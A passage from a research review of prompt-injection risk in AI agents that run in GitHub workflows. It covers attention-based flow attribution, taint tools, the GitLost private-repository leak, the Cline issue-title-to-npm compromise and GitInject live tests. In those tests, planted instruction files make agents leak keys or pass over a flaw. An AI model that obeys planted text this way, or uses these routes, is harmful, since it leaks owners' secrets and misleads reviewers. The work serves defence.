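Heavy attention doesn't prove that the output used an input either. A head can give a position most of its weight and then multiply the value it collected by a matrix that erases it, or another head can cancel its contribution. In the paper's opening example, a model reads both a user's query and a delimiter, but only the query determines its decision. Sightline therefore uses labelled calls to learn which reads affect the output. It records three statistics of each head's attention to a placeholder while the model writes its output, and a logistic regression trained on those calls turns them into a score. Qwen3-8B, one of the models tested, produces 3,456 numbers per placeholder. In the opening example, the query scores +5.7 and the delimiter −6.7.

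Some older methods instead measure how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) add small random disturbances to the model's internal representation of an input and measure the *mutual information* between the disturbance and the next token, which is how much the token reveals about the disturbance. Their proof that the method doesn't understate this flow of information is also machine-checked and holds only for small disturbances.

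Such signals weaken when the model is confident. If the model gives its chosen token probability *p*, the gradient of that token's log-probability is at most proportional to 1 − *p*. When a triage model answers "bug" with 99.9% probability, that factor is 0.001, even if the issue alone determined the answer. Qwen3-8B gave its chosen token more than 99% probability in about one output in five. On the most confident fifth of outputs, Xu and colleagues found that Sightline ranked a true flow above a non-flow in 91–96% of comparisons and GIF in 49–65%, where chance would give 50%. Adding up GIF's signal over 32 tokens raised its score to 63–75%. Štorek and colleagues report near-perfect recall, but they tested prompt injection and privacy leaks in agents, which may not involve many confident one-word answers.

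Removal tests avoid this problem by deleting an input and checking whether the original output becomes less likely. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2024) deletes random combinations of passages and fits a simple linear model to the results. But if the same text appears twice, removing one copy changes little because the other remains. Workflows can easily duplicate text, for example by pasting an issue's title into a prompt that also contains the whole event record. When Xu and colleagues added two extra copies of a value, the ranking score for removing one input at a time fell from 93–97% to 54–69%, while Sightline's stayed at 99% or higher.

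### The test on unseen repositories

Xu and colleagues trained Sightline on 8,105 pairs of placeholders and outputs, then tested it on 19,672 new pairs from 2,103 repository families (a repository and its forks). The new pairs are not all independent, because they come from 4,918 placeholders, each run through four small open models. As with PRISM, another model filled the placeholders with plausible values. Three commercial models then judged which placeholders reached the outputs, and their majority verdict became the reference answer.

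*Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for flows and non-flows. It suits this test because only 12–14% of the placeholders were non-flows, and a tool that labels every placeholder as a flow scores about 47. The table compares Sightline with the best of the other methods for each model.

| | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Macro-F1, Sightline | 86.0 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 81.1 |
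| Macro-F1, best other method | 80.2 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 79.1 |
| Spurious flows pruned at a 1% target, Sightline | 65.6% | 58.5% | 61.6% | 43.9% |
| Spurious flows pruned at a 1% target, best other method | 29.4% | 22.4% | 37.7% | 26.8% |

The small lead in macro-F1 on Nemotron is not statistically significant. Only 4 of Nemotron's 42 layers use attention. Many of the others move information between positions in a different way, which neither the theorem nor Sightline's measurements cover.

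The reference answers could share the blind spots of the models that produced them, so Xu and colleagues also planted unique names, numbers and links in placeholders. The outputs copied 476 of these values, and Sightline reported all 476. Each copy proves a flow from the placeholder to the output, so no labeller is needed. But copied values are the easiest flows to recognise, and the test gives little evidence of whether Sightline detects an input that changes a decision without appearing in the answer.

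The pruning figures are smaller as a share of all labels. Out of 1,000 placeholders, about 130 would not reach the output, and Sightline would correctly clear 57 to 85 of them. If it also missed 1% of the other 870, it would wrongly clear about 9. An analyst would have 7–9% fewer labels to handle, and roughly one in ten of the cleared labels would belong to an input that the output did use.

Sightline is fast enough to run on every call. It takes 0.12–0.20 seconds after the call, or adds about 2% to generation time if it runs alongside the model. It needs access to the model's attention weights, which commercial services don't provide, so Xu and colleagues also tried having one open model read another's recorded calls. The attention theorem would then apply to the model that reads the call, not to the one that wrote the output. Accuracy hardly changed on average, but the models they treated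 as closed were the same four small ones. The much larger commercial models in most agentic workflows may use their inputs differently.

### Removing labels in an agent

Xu and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo runs in which a Qwen3-8B agent was under attack, and compared methods on 120 of its tool-call turns at a target miss rate of 5%. Sightline removed 50% of the label creep, the labels that conservative merge had attached from inputs that did not flow into the output. The next best method removed 38%. Six methods removed at most 16%, including *RTBAS* (Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to screen tool calls for such dependencies.

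The researchers then applied a Fides-style policy that blocks any call with side effects if it carries an untrusted label. None of the 34 attack calls got through, but with so few calls, the true success rate for attacks could still be as high as about 8%. The attackers had also aimed their text at the agent and had not tried to mislead Sightline. Xu and colleagues report how many labels disappeared but not how many more legitimate tasks the agent could complete. A blocked action goes ahead only when its last untrusted label is gone, so removing half of the spurious labels might unblock far fewer than half of the actions.

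### What the 1% target guarantees

The guarantee comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that can put a limit on the error rate of any scoring system. Sightline takes *n* repository families with known answers and draws one true flow from each. It then sorts the flows' scores and sets a threshold τ:

```
k = α · (n + 1), rounded down
τ = the k-th smallest score
prune a placeholder if its score is below τ
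```

With 999 families and a target of 1%, *k* is 10. If the new flow comes from the same population as the other 999, it is equally likely to hold any rank among all 1,000, so its chance of falling below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000. With fewer than 99 families, *k* is zero and Sightline prunes nothing.

This argument assumes nothing about how the model works, but it does require the new families to be *exchangeable* with the calibration families, meaning that shuffling old and new together would not change the probabilities. Xu and colleagues list this assumption among their threats to validity and test it by calibrating on a different collection of repositories. The miss rate stayed near 1%, and Sightline still pruned 44–60% of spurious flows.

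The guarantee is also an average, so misses can concentrate where they do the most harm. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-8B with a 5% target, Sightline missed 10% of the true flows in the most confident fifth of outputs, which could well include triage labels and yes-or-no approvals. Calibrating each fifth separately kept every fifth within a 1% target, with slightly less pruning.

Dividing the data by confidence doesn't separate harmless inputs from dangerous ones. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequence for tool calls, using data in which about 12% of the fields decide where an action goes, such as the recipient of a payment. A 1% limit on violations across all fields would allow violations in about 8% of these fields (1% ÷ 0.12) if every violation fell there. Similarly, if outsiders' text accounted for 1% of the flows that Sightline draws,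 the tool could miss all of that text and still meet its target.

### When somebody chooses the inputs

An attacker has no reason to send text that resembles the calibration data. If an outsider finds wording that influences the output but gets a low score, they can use it every time, and the 1% limit doesn't apply to those calls. The attention theorem doesn't protect against this either. Sightline's regression gives some heads negative weights so that it can discount inputs the model attends to but doesn't use. More attention can therefore lower a placeholder's score, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem no longer certifies what the tool prunes. They don't discuss an attacker who adapts to Sightline, and nobody has yet shown such an attack.

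Related guarantees have failed in this way. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated a system to keep the correct answer to a multiple-choice question among its candidates 90% of the time. When they manipulated other text in the model's context but left the questions unchanged, the rate fell to 74%. In a group of questions where the model was less sure, it fell from 87% to 47%. In another test, they attacked only a chosen tenth of the questions and the overall rate dropped by four points, so someone monitoring the average could easily have missed the attack.

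Calibrating on attacked examples helps to some extent. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that a suitable attack during calibration can keep the guarantee close to its target over a range of attack strengths. Other repairs, such as the one in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025), hold for any change up to a fixed size. That limit suits small changes to an image's pixels, but a stranger can write any text in an issue.

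The problem is most serious for integrity labels, because an untrusted label marks text that an attacker may have chosen. The tool suits secrecy labels better, because the owner of a confidential document does not want to fool it. But hostile text elsewhere in the prompt could still change how the model uses the document, much as the surrounding text changed the answers in Hu and Su's experiment.

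It would be safer to use Sightline to choose which inputs to leave out, and then run the call again without them, as Siddiqui and colleagues do. If Sightline wrongly marked a stranger's issue as irrelevant, the second answer might be worse, but the issue's text would no longer be in the prompt. The stranger could still affect which other inputs Sightline kept. This method needs a second model call, and it doesn't help with tasks such as triage, where the agent has to use the stranger's text.

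## Which effects matter for security

An attacker's influence over a model's output does harm only through the output's effects. Like most taint tools, TaintAWI uses a list of sensitive operations to identify harmful effects. Such lists have worked well for conventional software, and they still catch most of the reported flaws in agent tools. But a listed operation may be harmless in its context, and an agent can do serious damage using only operations that nobody would think to list.

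### The same command in three tools

Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, compares three tools that an agent can call. Each of them runs an operating-system command. In outline, they look like this:

```
Tool A:  run(request)

Tool B:  request = "status"
         run(request)

Tool C:  if request in allowed_commands:
             run(request)
```

Tool A runs whatever the agent passes to it. Tool B overwrites the agent's value with a fixed one, so the agent can't affect the command. Tool C runs the agent's value only if it appears on a list of permitted commands. A search for command execution would report all three the same way.

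Cui therefore separates three levels of claim. A *security-sensitive operation* is a line of code that could have an effect that matters for security, and all three tools contain one. A *security-critical behaviour* is such an operation together with evidence of how an agent's data reaches it and what surrounds it. Whether the behaviour is a *vulnerability* also depends on who controls the value, whether the guards hold, what privileges the code has and what harm could follow. Tool A may be acceptable if only the computer's owner can talk to the agent, while Tool C may be vulnerable if its list is badly designed, as OpenClaw's was when approving a wrapper program also approved whatever the wrapper ran.

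Cui's tool, AgentSecGraph, starts from each sensitive operation *o* and collects the evidence around it in a record with seven elements:

```
C(o) = ⟨R, S, D, T, P, G, E⟩
```

Cui ran it on 67 open-source agent projects. In 51 minutes on a laptop, it found 23,866 sensitive operations and traced a dependency from a source to the operation for 41% of them. The table shows what it recovered for each element.

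| Element | What it records | Operations with this evidence |
|---|---|---:|
| R, agent relevance | Whether the code is something an agent can use | 749 with explicit signs of an agent framework |
| S, source | Where the value comes from | 9,821 |
| D, dependency | A route from the source to the operation | The same 9,821 |
| T, trust boundary | Whether the value comes from a less trusted part of the system | The same 9,821 |
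| P, privilege | The authority that the operation runs with | 0 |
| G, guards | Any visible check or restriction | 3,075 |
| E, effect | The kind of outside effect | All, filled in from the type of operation |

The record holds less information than its seven elements suggest. Cui treats the source, dependency and trust-boundary counts as one measurement, and the effect column adds nothing to the operation's type. The empty privilege row is the most serious gap for modelling a pipeline, because the same command can do far more in a job that publishes packages than in one that can only read code. An analyst of GitHub workflows can often fill that gap, since the workflow file can set the token's permissions and lists the secrets that each step receives.

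How much the tool could trace also varied a great deal between types of operation.

| Operation | Number found | With a dependency | With a possible guard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calling an external tool | 5,344 | 11% | 1% |
| Writing a file | 5,013 | 84% | 13% |
| Reading a file | 4,182 | 65% | 25% |
| Running a command | 2,722 | 34% | 12% |
| Controlling a browser | 588 | 2% | 2% |
| Deleting a file | 583 | 40% | 51% |

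Agents can have substantial influence even where the figure is low, because the tracing misses some dependencies. A browser-control tool exists so that a model can decide what the browser does, so the 2% probably reflects the limits of the tracing more than the behaviour of the programs. AgentSecGraph mostly follows values within a small stretch of code, and it can lose track of them when a framework registers a tool in one place and calls it in another. The 59% of operations without a dependency therefore include both operations that the agent can't influence and operations whose dependencies the tool missed.

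### What 22 cases can establish

Cui reproduced 22 of these behaviours in 13 projects under controlled conditions. One met the criteria for a vulnerability, and another awaited disclosure to the developers. The other 20 were not vulnerabilities under the conditions tested, because of guards or the way people use the software.

These numbers do not give a vulnerability rate, because Cui picked the cases for testing and five language models helped to decide which to examine first. Even in a random sample of this size, finding one vulnerability would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.1% to 23%. The cases do show that, in real projects, an agent's data can reproducibly reach a powerful operation without this being a vulnerability.

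The paper also doesn't report how many dangerous operations AgentSecGraph overlooks. Cui compiled an inventory of 344 operations in two projects to measure recall, but independent reviewers had not labelled all of it.

A smaller comparison used nine cases from those two projects and recorded five facts about each: the operation, its effect, the dependency, the trust boundary and the state of any guard. A plain list of sinks preserved 9 of the 45 facts, because it holds only one of the five by design. AgentSecGraph preserved 41. In the four cases where it lost a fact, the reference answer was that no guard existed, and the graph had no way to record this. An empty guard entry can therefore mean either that the operation is unprotected or that the tool did not detect the guard, so an analyst has to check by hand the cases most likely to be dangerous.

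### Tracing a model's output through application code

AgentSecGraph is meant to help people interpret operations. Two earlier tools look for vulnerabilities in the code of applications that call models, and both take the list of sensitive operations as given.

TaintP2X (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a static analysis tool, so it examines code without running it. CodeQL's ordinary rules lose track of data at the model call, whereas TaintP2X starts from the values that a model generates and follows them through the program towards sensitive operations. The paper calls the resulting flaws *prompt-to-anything injection*. This family is broader than the Prompt-to-Script paths of GitHub workflows, because the model's output may end up in any part of the application. The researchers found taint paths across 75 open-source repositories. Developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities and had fixed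 five of them. Seven is a minimum, because some developers may not have answered the reports.

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, which runs the application instead. AgentFuzz is a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to see which make it misbehave. Its inputs are prompts, and it searches for one that makes the agent perform a sensitive operation in a harmful way. The search is *grey-box*, meaning that it is guided by some information about what happens inside the program. By the time of the conference, the vulnerabilities AgentFuzz found had received 23 CVE numbers.

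A path from TaintP2X shows that the code would carry a harmful value from the model to the operation, but not that anyone can get the model to produce that value. A successful run of AgentFuzz shows that this is possible with at least one prompt and one model. A failed run is weak evidence of safety, because the fuzzer may not have tried the right wording. A prompt that works in a fuzzer may also need more control than an outsider has, since an issue fills only one slot in a maintainer's prompt.

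A study of reported flaws suggests that tools built on lists can still find many. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. It classed 43 of the 53 vulnerabilities collected (81%) as taint-style flaws, in which untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation. One was in a tool that converts web pages to plain formatted text and would fetch almost any address it received, including addresses on the server's internal network. The source and sink are obvious in that case, and the natural guard is a check on the address. The developers added one, but a user pointed out that it could still be bypassed.

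The 81% probably overstates how much a list can catch, because researchers report what they know how to look for, and a flaw with a familiar sink is easier to describe, reproduce and register. The same study sorted 1,856 MCP tools by function. Only 5% ran terminal commands and 6% gave access to files, while 44% carried out operations on some platform. Whether a platform operation matters for security usually depends on whose data it touches and who can see the result.

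### A harmless read and a harmless comment

The security company Noma found a case in which each operation was one the workflow was meant to perform. Levi's *GitLost* describes the workflow, which was built with GitHub Agentic Workflows. When somebody assigned an issue, the workflow read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

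The source was an issue in a public repository, written to look like a routine request from a sales executive. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent read the README files of a public and a private repository and posted the contents of both in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi found a rewording that got the model to comply. The demonstration ran in repositories that Noma had set up for the purpose, so it shows that the route works, but not that anyone has used it against a real organisation.

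No command ran, and the only change to the repository was one new comment. A list that left out file reads and comments would miss this leak, but including both would flag every workflow that answers questions. This pair of operations was harmful because the comment was visible to people who could not read the private file.

Fides's rule about who can read a channel suggests a check on permissions that an analyst can make before anything runs. For an agent that reads outside text, a leak is possible if

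```
readers(w) ⊄ readers(r)
```

for some place *r* that the agent can read and some place *w* where it can write. In words, somebody can read the place where the agent writes but not the place where it reads. In the GitLost workflow, *r* was a private repository and *w* was a public comment. Taking away the agent's access to private repositories would remove every such pair, and a workflow that answers issues in one public project rarely needs that access.

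TaintAWI counts four workflows that could send data out over the network. By this check, the number that could leak data is probably higher, because a workflow can also leak data in a public comment.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the general problem of an agent that has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak. A triage agent has to read untrusted content to do its job, so maintainers have to remove its access to private data or restrict where it can post. The trifecta is a test only for leaks, and an agent without private data can still delete a file or approve a bad change.

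### Effects with no operation to list

Suppose a maintainer uses an agent to review pull requests, and the agent posts its conclusion as a comment. An outsider proposes a change that contains a security flaw, with text elsewhere in the pull request that leads the agent to overlook it. The agent reads the same files and posts a comment, as it would in any review, but its judgement is wrong. AgentSecGraph's twelve types of operation, which include running commands, sending messages and changing permissions, would not capture the difference, because the attack adds no operation to an honest review.

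The harm comes later, when someone relies on the AI's review. A maintainer may merge the change after a quick look, or another job may merge it automatically. The sink on a data-flow diagram is therefore the merge, and the path to it includes the decision to merge. If a person makes that decision, no analysis of the workflow file will find the path, so the analyst has to ask the maintainers what they do differently when the review finds no problems.

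Such attacks are also hard to recognise afterwards. Human reviewers and models both often miss flaws, so one bad review is poor evidence of manipulation. A leaked credential or an unexpected command at least leaves something to investigate.

The best protection is to restrict what a favourable answer can achieve. If an agent's review can add objections but cannot replace a human approval, an outsider who manipulates the agent can only stop it from objecting, and the change still has to pass the review it would have faced without the agent. That protection weakens if people review less carefully because the agent has already looked. The same reasoning applies to other judgements, such as whether an issue is urgent or a bug report is a duplicate, though manipulating those usually does less damage.

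Another kind of harm comes from an ordinary operation that happens too often. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentDoS, a tool that looks for prompts that make an agent exhaust resources. It first analyses how the agent acquires and releases resources, then has a language model write prompts, suited to that agent's functions, that drive up consumption. In tests on 20 widely used open-source agents, it found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of them. A single model call or file download would have been unremarkable in any of these programs. AgentDoS found the vulnerabilities by looking for patterns in how a program manages resources, which can't be described by a list of individual calls.

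### How an issue title led to a published package

The compromise of Cline in February 2026 ended with the public release of an unauthorised package, which anybody would list as an effect that matters for security. But the release was several steps away from the workflow where the outsider's text came in.

On 21 December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, added a workflow in which Claude triaged new GitHub issues. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains that any GitHub user could start the workflow, which inserted the issue's title into Claude's prompt and let Claude run shell commands. The job's token could only read the repository and write to issues, and the only secret directly within reach was the API key for Claude.

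A *cache*, a store where workflows keep downloaded software packages so that later runs can reuse them, connected this job to the rest of Cline's pipeline. On GitHub, a job can read and write the repository's cache even if its workflow file contains nothing about caching, and jobs on the main branch share the same part of it. Cline's nightly release job ran on that branch and loaded packages from the cache. The table follows the route Khan describes.

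| Place | What the attacker's influence does there | What lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Issue title | Asks Claude to run a command | The workflow copies the title into the prompt |
| Triage job | Attacker's code runs | Claude has a command line |
| Shared cache | Altered packages replace the real ones | The triage job can write to the cache |
| Nightly release job | The altered packages run as code | The job loads them from the cache before it publishes |
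| Publishing tokens | The attacker copies them | The same job holds the tokens |
| npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages | A new version of Cline appears | npm accepts any valid token |

GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, which would once have been a serious obstacle to an attacker. In November 2025, a month before Cline added its triage workflow, GitHub changed how soon it removes old entries. According to Khan, this made it much easier to replace a cache's contents from a single run. A map of the pipeline made in early November would therefore have been wrong by December, even if nobody had changed the repository.

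An attacker who stole a token from Cline's nightly release job could publish a version that ordinary users would install, not just a test version. The two registries for editor extensions tied each token to a publisher, and npm tied it to a package. Cline used the same publisher and the same npm package for nightly and production releases.

### What Khan demonstrated and what the intruder did

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. He published his account on 9 February, after receiving no substantive reply. He had tested the entry point in a copy of the repository, using his own key, and Claude ran the command in every attempt. He had also used the cache technique successfully against other projects. He did not carry out the whole chain against Cline. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records his later statement that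 he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

Someone other than Khan used the method against Cline's repository. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account whose name imitated GitHub's automation had opened the issue in Cline's repository on 28 January, twelve days before Khan published. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and gave it an innocuous title. The original title was very similar to those in Khan's tests, and the intruder could have found the method in Khan's test copy, which had been public.

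From 31 January to 3 February, several nightly release runs failed, and Khan recognised the trace they left as the one his own cache-poisoning tool leaves. On 10 February an anonymous sender told him they had working credentials for npm and for one of the extension registries. On 17 February someone used Cline's npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line tool. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program users had not asked for.

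The hostile issue and the unauthorised package are well documented, but the steps between them are inferred. Khan and Bargury present no log of Claude acting on the issue's title or of the token leaving the nightly job. Before the package appeared, Khan wrote that the triage workflow was the most obvious way in but that he couldn't be sure. Afterwards, he could only presume that the publisher was the same intruder. Bargury, who investigated with an AI forensic tool, attributes the whole chain to the account with high confidence. The inference is strong because the traces appear in the right places and the right order, and no competing explanation accounts for them as well.

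Bargury also concludes that the account probably belonged to a bug hunter, because the package did little harm and the same account had tried a branch-name attack on a New Relic test repository the day before. That may be right, but installing software on strangers' computers goes well beyond ordinary bug hunting.

The damage was much smaller than Khan had feared. He had warned that malicious updates could reach millions of developers through their editors, but Cline states that the editor extensions were never affected. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the incident affected people who installed version 2.3.0 during a period of about eight hours. The damage was limited largely because the intruder held back. They could have used the same token to publish almost any code in the same package.

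### Where a map of one workflow stops

An analyst who mapped only the triage workflow would have found the entry point, since TaintAWI's rules would give a P2A path, but would have underestimated the severity. The workflow file showed a weak token and one secret, with no reference to the cache, so the worst outcome would have seemed to be some vandalised issues and a stolen key for Claude.

A map of the nightly release workflow would have looked even safer, because that workflow read the project's own code and a list of its event fields would have included no attacker-controlled source. The cache appeared in the workflow file, but to see the risk an analyst would have had to know that a stranger could influence its contents.

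The path appears only when one map shows both workflows and the cache that one job writes and another reads. Labels, comments, branches and saved files also belong on the map whenever another workflow reads them. For each job that an outsider can influence, the analyst needs to list everything the job can write, including anything the workflow file doesn't mention, and then find out which other jobs read it. This makes the map larger, but usually only a few jobs hold publishing credentials, so it can be quicker to start from those and work backwards through everything they load.

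A map of all Cline's workflows would still have been incomplete if it ended at GitHub. Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval. That requirement protected the production workflow, but someone with the token could publish directly to npm without approval.

The exposed npm token also still worked after Cline fixed its workflows. Cline's post-mortem, which skybrian (2026) quotes at length in *Postmortem*, says the company removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of Khan's publication and began replacing its credentials. It deleted the wrong token, then checked a page in npm's settings that listed no active tokens, although the exposed one was still active. Two days later Cline told Khan that it had revoked every earlier token, but six days after that the intruder used the exposed one. By then no workflow contained the original flaw, so a new scan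 of the repository would have found nothing.

Cline has since stopped loading cached packages in its publishing workflows. Its publishing process also now supports OpenID Connect, which lets a job prove its identity to npm and receive a short-lived credential instead of using a permanent token. A thief would have little time to use such a credential, but hostile code running inside the publishing job could still request a new one, so keeping the shared cache out of that job is still necessary.

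## From a path on the map to a working attack

The attack on Cline's pipeline worked only because several conditions held at once. If any one had been false, the attack would have failed, but a map of the data flows would have looked much the same. TaintAWI checks triggers and guards for this reason. Permissions and the state of the runner matter just as much, and a workflow file shows only part of either.

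### What must hold besides the flow

| Condition | Where an analyst can check it | Example of what would stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider can start the run, or get text into a run that somebody else starts | The trigger and conditions in the workflow file, and the repository's approval settings | GitHub never starts the job for a pull request from a fork |
| No working guard blocks the path | The action's settings, and the code of the version in use | A caller check rejects the outsider |
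| The job has the permission that the effect needs | The token's permissions, the secrets and any cloud accounts | A read-only token can't push a commit |
| The runner's state allows the effect | The runner itself, during a run | The credential is not on the machine, or the network blocks the way out |
| The model does what the text asks | Repeated trials | The model ignores the request |

It is easy to misjudge who can start a run. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that failed for this reason alone. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest weaknesses in a workflow where an agent repairs failed builds. Claude suggested putting instructions in the output of a failing test, which the agent would read in the build log. From the repository owner's account, this worked in all five runs, and the agent moved a release tag to an unreviewed commit.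 From an outsider's fork, the job never started, because the workflow ran only if a certain field in the event record had a value, and GitHub leaves that field empty for forks. Claude had correctly identified the source, the tool and the target, but the standard attacker could not use the path.

A repository's settings can also hold an outsider's workflow run until a maintainer approves it. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a security non-profit, recommends requiring approval for everyone outside the project, not just first-time contributors, because an attacker can submit a harmless correction first and an attack later. The setting covers pull requests from forks, so it would not protect a triage workflow that starts when somebody opens an issue.

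Permission made the GitLost leak possible, because the workflow that Levi tested could read the organisation's private repositories.

The runner's state is the hardest of these conditions to determine from the workflow file, because much of it comes from defaults. Most workflows begin with `actions/checkout`, GitHub's standard action for fetching a project's code. Unless the maintainer turns this off, the action saves the job's token in a file on the runner so that later steps can use it. A maintainer may withhold the token from the agent's step without realising that a copy is on the disk.

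### Live tests in temporary repositories

GitInject, the framework that Isbarov and colleagues built, checks all these conditions together by running real workflows. For each test, it creates a temporary public repository, adds the workflow and any secrets it needs, plants the hostile text, and triggers the event. GitHub then runs the job as it would for any project. When the job finishes, GitInject examines the result and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid every bill, so the tests didn't affect anyone else's projects.

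When an attack left a mark on the repository, such as a token in a comment, an ordinary program checked for it through GitHub's API. Such a program doesn't follow instructions in injected text. An attack on a reviewer's judgement succeeds when the review fails to mention a flaw, so it leaves no such mark. For those cases, a Gemini model judged the review against a written standard, and the researchers checked every verdict they reported.

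They tested eleven named attacks on five workflows, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They assumed the standard attacker and a fully automated workflow, in which no maintainer approves the run. Such workflows could be common. A GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's action, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's, but it did not show how many of them outsiders could trigger.

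Not every attack applied to every workflow, which left 23 combinations of attack and workflow to try. In 15 of them, the attack worked against at least one model.

| Aim of the attack | Combinations tried | Successful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Make a reviewer overlook a flaw | 6 | 5 |
| Reveal private information | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's bill | 4 | 4 |

Every provider's agent was open to at least one attack that the researchers rate as highly severe. The only leak of private information came from Cline's agent running GPT-4o mini, which listed the owner's private repositories in reply to an issue. The attack that runs up the owner's bill doesn't require the model to disobey its instructions, because it only gives the reviewer a very long pull request to work through. One such run with Claude Opus 4.7 cost $1.11. A run in which the model refused still cost $0.32,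 because the owner pays for the text that the model reads.

Isbarov and colleagues changed the trigger in Google's published workflow from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target`, because GitHub otherwise withholds secrets from a fork's pull request, leaving the agent without a key for its model. Google documents this option with a security warning. They left the Claude and Codex review workflows on `pull_request`, where the same restriction should apply, and they do not explain how those agents obtained a key or permission to post comments. A project that uses either workflow exactly as published may therefore be less exposed to strangers than the figures suggest. The test conditions match those of projects that have loosened the restriction to give outsiders automatic reviews.

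### The same request in a description and in an instruction file

The most informative experiment kept the workflow, the model and the request the same and changed only where the request appeared. One version put it in the pull request's description, which the workflow includes in the prompt as outside content. The other put it in an instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md`, which the attacker added to the proposed change and the agent loaded before it began the review.

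For the attack on judgement, the pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret tokens. Claude found the flaw when there was no instruction file. When a file put such flaws outside the scope of the review, Claude reported only unrelated problems and wrote that the token comparison was fine. In another pair of tests, the attacker asked Gemini for the key that the agent uses to call its model. Each test was run five times on each of three Gemini models. The request failed every time when it was in the pull request description and succeeded every time when it was in the instruction file.

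The table counts the attacks that worked against each model. It leaves out the attack on the bill and the tests of Cline's agent.

| Model | Through a pull request or issue | Through an instruction file |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
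| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

These models date from 2024 to the first half of 2026, and all three companies have since released newer ones. The table is still good evidence that the route matters, but it doesn't reliably indicate how a current model would behave.

Isbarov and colleagues report that the file succeeded where the description failed in ten of fourteen paired comparisons. Those fourteen cover only the seven models on which an instruction file had already worked. Across all eighteen comparisons, which include Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, only the file worked in ten, both routes worked in four, and neither worked in four.

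The paper argues that once an agent has loaded an instruction file, the model can't distinguish a stranger's file from the owner's. Models probably can't tell who wrote the file, but two still refused. They may have found the instructions suspicious regardless of the author, in which case a more plausible file might succeed. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the third company's most capable model in the test, followed the instructions in both files, so a maintainer can't assume that the next model will solve the problem. With two file attacks per model, the results can't separate the effects of capability, training and the standing instructions that each agent adds.

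On GitHub, each attack either succeeded in all five runs against a given model or failed in all five. The particular wording might have caused this uniformity, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks per route and ran each paraphrase once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All twenty in instruction files worked and all twenty in descriptions failed, so the exact wording is unlikely to explain the results for that model and workflow. The test didn't cover attackers who revise the text after each failure, and an attack that fails in five out of five runs could still have a fairly high success rate.

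### GitLab and Hugging Face

The instruction-file route does not depend on GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues moved two of the attacks on Claude Code to GitLab, another host for software projects, and to Hugging Face, which mainly hosts AI models and datasets. The table shows how many of five runs succeeded.

| Attack | Route | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Make the reviewer overlook a flaw | Instruction file | 5 | 5 | 5 |
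| Make the reviewer overlook a flaw | Description | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steal a token | Instruction file | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Steal a token | Description | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The file worked every time on all three platforms. Surprisingly, a request in the description obtained the token in every run on Hugging Face, although it failed elsewhere. The researchers suspect that the agent there gives a description the same authority as project instructions, but they did not examine its internals. They also wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so these results do not cover GitLab's own AI product, Duo. The Hugging Face results give analysts a reason to repeat a test after moving a workflow, even if the agent and the prompt stay the same.

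### What simulated tests get wrong

Live tests take one to two minutes each and use up paid computing time. Most research on prompt injection instead gives a model simulated tools and records which ones it tries to use. Isbarov and colleagues compared three such systems, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, with live results. AgentDojo is the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for Fides. InjecAgent tests whether agents with tools follow instructions planted in what they read, and ToolEmu uses a language model to simulate the tools.

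The comparison covered 69 channels. A channel is one combination of an attack, a model and a task, such as asking Claude Haiku 4.5 for a token during a code review. Fourteen channels succeeded in a live workflow.

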